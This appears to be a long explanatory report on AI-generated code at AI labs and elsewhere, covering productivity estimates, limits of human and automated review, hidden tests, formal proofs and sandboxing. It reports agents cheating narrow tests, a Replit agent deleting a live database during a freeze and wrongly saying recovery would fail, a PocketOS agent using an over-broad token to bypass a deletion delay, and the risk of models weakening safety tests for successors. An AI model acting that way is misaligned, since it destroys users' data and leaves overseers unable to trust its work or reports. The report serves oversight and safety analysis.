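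Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the figure of 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company had put off the job and would probably have kept doing so, so the fixes were clearly useful but didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

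In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The estimate is also for output rather than value, and the technical workers in METR's wider survey reported much smaller gains in the value of their work than in its speed.

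Ordinary companies have seen much smaller increases in code, such as the 30% that Chen and Stratton found. But the surge isn't limited to AI labs. Anthropic notes that GitHub as a whole received about a billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. At that rate, it would receive 14 times its 2025 total in a year.

### What eight times as much code might be worth

Kwa tried to work out how much more research gets done when code output rises eightfold. He assumed that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, research output depends on the amount of code *C* and the amount of other work *W*:

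output = *C*^β × *W*^(1−β)

If code output rises by a factor of *M* and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of *M*^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding (0.5). If *M* = 8, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The result might depend on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about which experiment to run. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, in Kwa's comparison, and more of one is little use without more of the other. When it is high, they are like butter and margarine. If AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, their overall gain *U* follows from two equations:

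*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

The first gives the gain from a known speed-up in coding. The second connects that speed-up to the amount of code, which is what Anthropic measures. For *M* = 8, the gain hardly depends on σ. If σ is low, researchers move most of their time to other work, so an eightfold rise in code requires an extremely large speed-up in coding. If σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel when *M* is near e², or 7.4.

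That is partly luck, and it doesn't hold for the third-quarter figure. The last two columns apply Kwa's equations to *M* = 45.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding, *M* = 8 | Overall gain, *M* = 8 | Speed-up per hour of coding, *M* = 45 | Overall gain, *M* = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.75 times | 550 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.83 times | 45 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.91 times | 23 times | 12.2 times |

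Kwa thought it reasonable to assume that AI made an hour of coding less than 23 times as productive. For *M* = 45, even the smallest speed-up in the table is about 23-fold, and it comes with a twelvefold gain in research output, far more than Anthropic or METR has reported. Engineers who leave many agents running may now exceed Kwa's limit. But it is more likely that many of the new lines are worth much less than those of 2024, or that the company changed how it counts them.

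The eightfold figure could also include many lines of little value. Kwa considers several possibilities:

- AI may speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly. With reasonable numbers for this, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- Models may use more lines for the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 times, and the gain to about 2.
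- People may build things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues have made a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and redone a whole statistical method for a single check.
- Researchers may spend more time on code than is good for their research, perhaps because working with an agent is fun.

He doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Models already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and the later models didn't seem much wordier than the earlier ones. AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simplest model would give a gain of 3.2. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the gain is probably above 2.

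Nate Rush, a colleague at METR who worked on its trials, also finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush says that if the models' code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. In Kwa's simplest model, that would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive. Rush's numbers are guesses, but so are nearly all the other assumptions that separate 1.6 from 2.8, including the assumption that researchers spent half their time coding. Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling its new code and checking how much of it does anything useful.

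Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't show how much faster AI itself improves, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up overall progress by 1.77 times, and doubling the pace of progress requires making them about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times for the same doubling, and mentions another model that gives about eight.

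Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica explains. That would mean a speed-up of about 1.8 times from AI alone, which fits Anthropic's statement fairly well and is close to the result of Greenblatt's formula. The agreement may be a coincidence, since METR's estimate of the overall pace falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

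### Who directs the work

When an engineer asks Claude to fix a broken button, the model writes the code, but the engineer has still decided what needed fixing. Anthropic describes a career in three steps: junior employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones work out how to reach a given goal, and senior ones decide which goals are worth pursuing. The company thinks Claude can now do much of the work at the first two steps but remains well behind people at the third.

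Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's own models rated samples of the work, and by their ratings Claude led 26% of it in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company wants to detect a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" by making larger decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

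The 26% is less certain than a count of the lines Claude wrote. Records of who wrote each line may be imperfect, but deciding who led a project also takes judgement. If a researcher suggests a topic and the model plans and runs every experiment, two careful people might disagree about who was in charge. The ratings also come from models judging the work of similar models. If they make the same mistakes every month, the rise since February would still be informative even if the 26% were wrong.

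Some of Anthropic's experiments show where the models are strong. In one, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The goal and the scoring method were fixed in advance, as they are in many coding benchmarks.

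In a more open-ended project, several agents worked on a problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result possible. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

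Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step within a project. It found 129 points in real sessions from early 2026 where a researcher had chosen the wrong direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But at 127 other points, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model like this would be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but the results don't support leaving all the decisions to it.

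OpenAI divides work between models and people in a similar way. It said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model.

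Models also fail at some of the coding they are given. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing in a day. A lab whose models write most of its code may still need people to break up the hardest jobs, spot failed attempts and start again.

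### Models that help build the next model

A fault in generated code can affect a company's product, and at an AI lab it can also affect the next model. 金融界 reports that Claude now helps process training data, evaluate models and audit their safety, among other jobs. The code for this work determines what a new model learns and whether anyone notices if it behaves badly.

Suppose Claude writes a test that gives a new model a thousand dangerous requests and counts how often it refuses. If some requests time out and the test records them as refusals, the new model will look safer than it is. Its developers may then give it more freedom, perhaps letting it write the next test. A person could make the same mistake, but a model can repeat it in hundreds of tests within hours, and a second model from the same family may not notice it.

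A model could also do this deliberately. Today's models sometimes act against their developers' wishes, and Anthropic warns that such behaviour could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. A model with unwanted aims could weaken the tests it writes for its successor. The overall share of machine-written code is a poor guide to this danger. If the remaining 10%, written by people, included all the safety tests, the risk would be lower than if it consisted of web pages, but the published figures don't break the code down this way.

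Labs have reasons to let models do this work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that capable systems could help defend against dangerous ones. The experiment on supervising stronger models is an early example. People also write bad tests, and many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own. If a lab used models for everything except safety work, its safety research would probably fall behind.

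In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

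## Can reviewers keep up with machine-written code?

A coding agent can write code about six times as fast as a person can read it carefully. Many projects now use other models to do much of the reading, and at least one company forbids its staff to review code.

### What review is for

Besides finding defects, code reviews spread knowledge through a team, introduce new members to the code and give an organisation control over what it merges, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). For example, a colleague who reviews the expense tracker's switch to payday months may catch a mistake about February, and she will also know where to look if the totals go wrong while the author is on holiday.

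Approval also makes the reviewer answerable for the change, along with its author. An agent can't take the author's share of the responsibility. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer still has to own the design and maintain the system after release. A second model may find defects as well as a colleague would, but then nobody on the team learns from doing the review.

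### 150 hours of reading

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets totaling 617 programs, written by developers who followed a disciplined personal method of working. Code reviews done at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an agent that built a design tool from an empty repository. It ran for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, or 1,200 an hour. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read the result. To keep up with such an agent running around the clock, a company would need 18 people each reading for eight hours a day, and they might still miss almost half of the defects.

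Reading faster doesn't solve the problem. A study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, summarised on CMCrossroads, put the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The vendor of Cisco's review software wrote the summary, and the data are from 2006, but this limit is already higher than Kemerer and Paulk's.

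Choi's run was an experiment, and everyday work produces far less code. At the company that doubled its pull requests, reading the average developer's monthly output at 200 lines an hour would take about 13 hours, up from just under four, if every change were of median length. A team can manage that, though long changes push the real figure higher. Machine-written code may also take longer to read per line. Developers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complain that they have to reconstruct the intention behind it because there is no author to ask.

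### How people review agents' work on GitHub

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Researchers usually work with the 33,596 from repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of those and Claude Code only 459. The results therefore mainly describe Codex as it was in 2025.

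Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of the agents' pull requests received no review. That share depends heavily on which repositories the agents worked in, so the last two columns below compare agents and people in the same repositories. All the shares are calculated from the published counts.

| Who reviewed the pull request | By agents, all repositories | By agents, shared repositories | By people, shared repositories |
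|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 24% | 14% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Duma and colleagues counted nearly everything else as human review, including a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so careful reading was rarer than these figures suggest.

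Two other studies seem to contradict each other about whether people are checking agents' code more or less closely over time. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest.

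Both trends could be real. Yu and colleagues tracked how the same people reviewed as they gained experience, while the other study measured whether anybody reviewed a change. Yu and colleagues' data also end at about the time the fall in unreviewed changes began. Rising approval doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers became careless. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human work in the same repositories fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming lenient. The agents were updated during those months, and reviewers may have commented less because the code had fewer faults, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether it improved.

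In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The classification matters because that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality, because a good change can be rejected when its review is abandoned or it duplicates other work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts from 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular repositories, 61% of which were merged. Projects usually accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, though at least one study found higher acceptance for Claude and Codex. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-checked sample in which most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates, and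 failed builds or tests.

These studies also don't count the defects that reviewers missed. The nearest evidence is a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh by Latif and colleagues. In it, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and those who read carefully reported fewer such bugs. Nearly every programmer has probably approved a colleague's bug at some point too, so the 99.1% means that the problem is common among users but doesn't measure how often it happens.

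### Does polished code get an easier ride?

Human code often has warning signs, such as clumsy names or missing explanations, that help reviewers see where to be careful. Generated code tends to look clean whether or not it works. In the documents that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some developers say this polish makes reviewers less careful. Others say they have learned to distrust it and read every line.

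*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers read code differently when they are told that AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, apart from faults that the researchers added, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it carried the label. However, their eyes did not make shorter jumps between resting points, which would have been a sign of closer inspection.

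The label attracted attention, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score how many faults people found, so there is no evidence that the extra time helped. They also didn't vary how polished the code looked. A label may lose its effect at a company where it would appear on nearly every change. People who know their eyes are being tracked also probably read more carefully than people with 30 pull requests waiting.

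### What automated reviewers catch

If people can't read all the code, a model can read it first. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt agents.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool in which several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes. In Anthropic's own use, the tool found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. The tool doesn't approve or block changes, so a person still decides whether to accept them.

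InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. The low earlier share suggests that human reviews were often light.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. That is an impressively low rate of false alarms, but engineers may ignore some bad suggestions without marking them. The rate also doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses.

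### A third of the old bugs

A company can test an automated reviewer on past code changes that it knows caused bugs. Anthropic did this with its own reviewer and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat website.

This test is harder than it sounds because every one of those bugs had already got past its author and any existing checks. Catching a third of them is therefore an improvement on those checks. The bugs also did real damage, unlike faults that researchers plant for an experiment.

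But "would have caught" assumes that an engineer would have read the warning, believed it and acted on it in time. The fraction also doesn't count the warnings the reviewer would have raised on harmless changes. And a retrospective test may give the model information it wouldn't have had at the time, for instance if its training data or the repository included the later fix.

No reviewer, including Claude, caught the other two thirds. Some of those bugs were probably impossible to see in the code change itself, such as faults that appear only under heavy traffic or when another system behaves unexpectedly. A better model might find others. The published fraction doesn't separate the two kinds or show whether the worst incidents were among those caught.

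As a rough calculation, if a reviewer prevents a third of incidents, a company can merge one and a half times as much code before incidents return to their old level, assuming each line is as risky as before. With eight times as much code, it would have more than five times as many incidents. Much of the extra code at AI labs is probably less important than the old code, so the real increase in incidents should be smaller, but a reviewer that catches a third of the serious bugs can't offset an eightfold rise in output by itself.

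### Do models miss the same mistakes?

Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching what excellent engineers had missed, so it is weak evidence of how well Claude catches problems it missed itself.

Suppose a program has 100 bugs and each of two reviewers finds 60 of them. If they miss bugs independently, 16 will remain after both reviews. If they miss the same bugs, 40 will remain, because the second review finds nothing new. Two models trained on much of the same public code could be closer to the second case than two people with different careers would be.

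The evidence on this is indirect. All the models in Churilov's test invented some of the same package names, which shows that models from different companies can share an error. But the agents in the study by Wu and colleagues failed on partly different tasks. Deng and colleagues found that an agent's review of its own changes hardly helped, while separate auditing agents with security instructions found many flaws. Changing the model, the instructions or the context may each help, but these results don't show which matters most.

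A direct test would have several models review their own and one another's natural mistakes, and compare how many they caught. Without such a test, using a different company's model as the reviewer is a sensible precaution, though it isn't guaranteed to help. It won't help with some mistakes. For example, a reviewer that sees only the request for "monthly totals" may well assume calendar months, as the agent that wrote the tracker did.

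### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers also need skill, and they may not acquire it if an agent does the programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

Participants who used the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who didn't, a gap the researchers report as 17%. They weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and those who used the assistant scored lower at every level of experience.

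The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
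| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the most curious ones may have learned more regardless of which approach they chose. They used a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less thought from the user. Their experiment measured what people learned in an hour, so it can't show whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

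Studies outside professional programming found similar effects, except when people used AI to support their own practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 school students in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved considerably. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers. The results suggest that in-person contests without AI admit those who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. That study didn't assign anyone to use AI, so it is weaker evidence of cause.

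A skilled developer may still not understand a particular program. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% of developers agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain. Seniority didn't predict who understood the code. Developers understood code that they had written themselves or that followed their team's conventions, so a team may understand more of its agents' code if it makes them follow familiar patterns.

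Agarwal and colleagues call the shortfall "comprehension debt" and describe how it could make itself worse. A rushed reviewer learns little about the code, which makes the next review harder and more superficial. They built this theory from what developers write online and present it for others to test. If it is right, a team could keep its reviews on schedule for months while getting steadily worse at them.

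### Must a person read every change?

StrongDM, a security software company, has replaced human code review with automated testing. Its rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains that the company's agents at first cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what a user would do, often stored them where the coding agents couldn't alter them, and had a model judge how often the software would satisfy the user. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

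The best argument for this approach is that reviewers have already stopped reading all the code carefully. Even under good conditions, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour misses many defects, and one who skims 1,000 lines an hour does little more than sign off on the code. A scenario only has to be written once and can then be used to check every later version. However, McCarthy gives no figures for how often StrongDM's software fails, and a model that judges scenarios could miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

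Defenders of reading the code can reply that somebody has to think of a test scenario before it can catch anything. A reader may notice something nobody would have thought to test, such as the login route with a fixed password that one agent added. Reading also keeps people able to repair the program when the agent can't. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds the legal concern that abandoning review upsets how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

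A company can hold engineers accountable for code they haven't read, much as it holds managers accountable for their staff. But those engineers may be unable to fix a failure quickly or explain it to a customer or a court. This problem matters much more for a payment system than for a dashboard that five colleagues use. The case for reading every line is therefore strongest where a failure would hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

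Many teams try to have people read only the riskiest changes and leave the rest to automatic checks. If only a tenth of Choi's 30,000 lines needed careful reading, the work would fall from 150 hours to 15. Agarwal and colleagues expect such a policy to shorten delays, and a rule that a person must approve everything to lengthen them. But it is hard to tell which tenth that is. A team that sent only login and payment code to a person could easily miss the invoice flaw, which is in an ordinary database query.

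## What can be checked without reading every line?

Someone who never opens the code can still test what it does, prove some facts about it, and limit the damage it can cause. Each of these measures protects against only certain failures. A test with two customers would expose the invoice flaw, but the shop would need a backup to recover its customer records if the agent deleted them.

### Tests the agent can't see

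An acceptance test checks whether a finished program does what its owner wanted. These tests are most useful when someone other than the coding agent decides the right answers before any code exists and stores them where the agent can't read or edit them. The owner of the expense tracker could list ten real purchases from March and April and work out the total for each pay period by hand. If the agent takes "monthly" to mean calendar months rather than pay periods, her tests will fail even though the agent's own tests pass.

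Separate tests also catch shortcuts, such as the function at StrongDM that always returned "true". A second agent can turn the owner's examples into working tests, but it shouldn't make up the expected results.

There is good evidence that hidden tests find faults the agent missed. In *Zero2Repo*, they found such faults in nearly half of the projects they could check completely. The tests stop being hidden if the owner pastes each failure into the next prompt, since the agent can then write code for just those cases. A workable compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide the rest until the end, as *MirrorCode* does.

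The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate the owner wants to rule out. If a program fails on 1% of real purchases, its chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An owner who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Being equally confident that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes with no failures. The estimate applies only to cases like those in the sample, and a sample of honest customers' requests won't include one from someone who changes an invoice number.

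### Proof that covers every input

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a test tries. Somebody writes the requirement as a formal specification, a statement precise enough for a computer to check. For the tracker, the specification might be that the category totals add up to the month's total, whatever the user enters. An agent then writes a proof that the code meets it, and a program called a proof checker checks each step. The owner has to understand the specification but doesn't have to read the proof or, in principle, the code.

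Proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. The post describes using AI models to write proofs about a program that unpacks files compressed in the Zstandard format. The program is written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its functions builds a table, and the official standard provides three sample results for it. Several models could prove four properties of every table the function can build, such as that no entry leads outside the table. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite part of the function to make it easier to prove, and the finished program is ten times slower than the usual tool.

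*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested agents on 159 existing Rust programs, each with a human-written specification. An agent could make up to 100 tool calls per program. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs correct, and GPT-6 Sol proved 18.9%. Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% in the same harness, so the ability is very recent. Larger programs were much harder. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 89.2% of the smaller programs, which averaged 87 lines, and on 50.0% of the larger ones, which averaged 289.

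Whole projects are much bigger than that. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) pointed out in February that AI could not yet prove Carlini's 100,000-line compiler correct. Results are better in Dafny, a language whose automatic solver fills in many proof steps. The system described in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in an established benchmark, or 92.7%.

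The proofs in *AutoSpec* are also about slightly different programs from the ones that run. Li and Wang replace the computer's approximate decimal numbers with exact ones to make the arithmetic manageable. In exact arithmetic, 19.99 times 100 is 1,999, so the first version of the expense tracker could have had a valid proof of this kind even though it lost a cent on that amount.

### Is the specification right?

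A program can pass a proof checker without being shown to do what it should. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the checker examines it, and software translates it into Python. On one set of short problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only basics, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% referred to a definition in a separate specification. The method's instructions hadn't asked for one, so the problem is more the misleading use of "verified" than the model's performance.

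The researchers' own system rejects any program whose stated result doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the programs it accepted on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% on another, failed hidden tests. This can happen when, as in one of their examples, a function is supposed to return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies that specification. A simple precaution is to check that the specification rejects some known wrong answers.

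In one of the best-known proofs by AI, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the programming language Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original (Lean, 2026). A program that copied its input without compressing anything would also satisfy that theorem, so it is important that the Lean version passed a test suite too.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this library. An agent ran it more than 105 million times on deliberately odd inputs and found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered. It found two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archives, which the proofs didn't cover. A 156-byte archive with a gigantic file size written in it made the program run out of memory. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that all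 Lean programs rely on.

Proof checkers can also have faults. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get any false statement accepted. An independent checker didn't share that fault, but it had a different bug, and a single proof could exploit both. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text function and the compiled version. The checker itself was sound, and the proof's list of assumptions revealed the trick because it included the assumption that the compiler is correct. Owners should therefore look at that list and use a second checker, especially because agents sometimes take shortcuts to pass a check.

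Trying to prove properties of code can also reveal ordinary bugs. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents wrote both specifications and proofs for three real codebases. They produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Because the agents chose what to prove, the number of theorems doesn't show how much of what users need the proofs cover.

### Two deleted databases

Tests and proofs check the program, but an agent can do damage while building it. A sandbox prevents much of this damage by having the agent work on a copy of the project, with invented data and no passwords for live systems, and by letting it contact only approved websites.

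In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried anyway and got the data back.

SaaStr says Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But he hadn't realised that the application used one database for both development and the live site. An agent may fail to follow a freeze written in its prompt, but it can't delete a live database it has no access to. Replit now gives each published application a separate production database.

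PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds. The agent assumed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to the test environment.

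Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment. Deleting a volume through Railway's website would have started a 48-hour waiting period, but the agent used a programming interface that had no such delay. The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway recovered the data, apparently all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway now applies the delay to deletions made through either the website or the programming interface.

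A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to undo. Requiring approval might have helped too, depending on which system enforced it. Prisma, which makes database tools, has its software refuse the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents. That wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which bypassed such tools and contacted the hosting company directly. The safest place for the rule is the system that holds the data, because every command to delete the data has to go through it. It is best to ask for approval only when an action can't be undone, since people who approve dozens of harmless commands an hour will probably stop reading them.

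Backups that the agent can't reach protect against mistakes that get past the other barriers. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that in September 2026, an agent rebuilding a test environment followed links that looked like ordinary folders into a developer's live files. It deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes and ruined the project's Git history. Other developers criticised the lack of a remote copy. Antipov describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data. A trial restore would have shown in advance what was missing.

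Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, and nobody can estimate the risk from that count without knowing how many agents were in use. The individual cases are still good evidence about which barriers matter. But none of these barriers improves the program itself, so the invoice flaw would still pass from the sandbox to the live site.

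### Releasing to a few customers first

Some faults, including many caused by heavy traffic, appear only when real people use a program. In a gradual release, a small share of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. Software monitors the new version for errors and switches everyone back if there are too many.

Suppose a shop handles 5,000 orders a day, and a new version of its software charges the wrong amount on one order in 500. If every order goes through the new version, about ten customers a day pay the wrong amount, or 100 over ten days. If only 2% of orders go through it, that is 1,000 orders in ten days. The chance of at least one wrong charge is then 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86%, and the shop would expect two wrong charges instead of 100.

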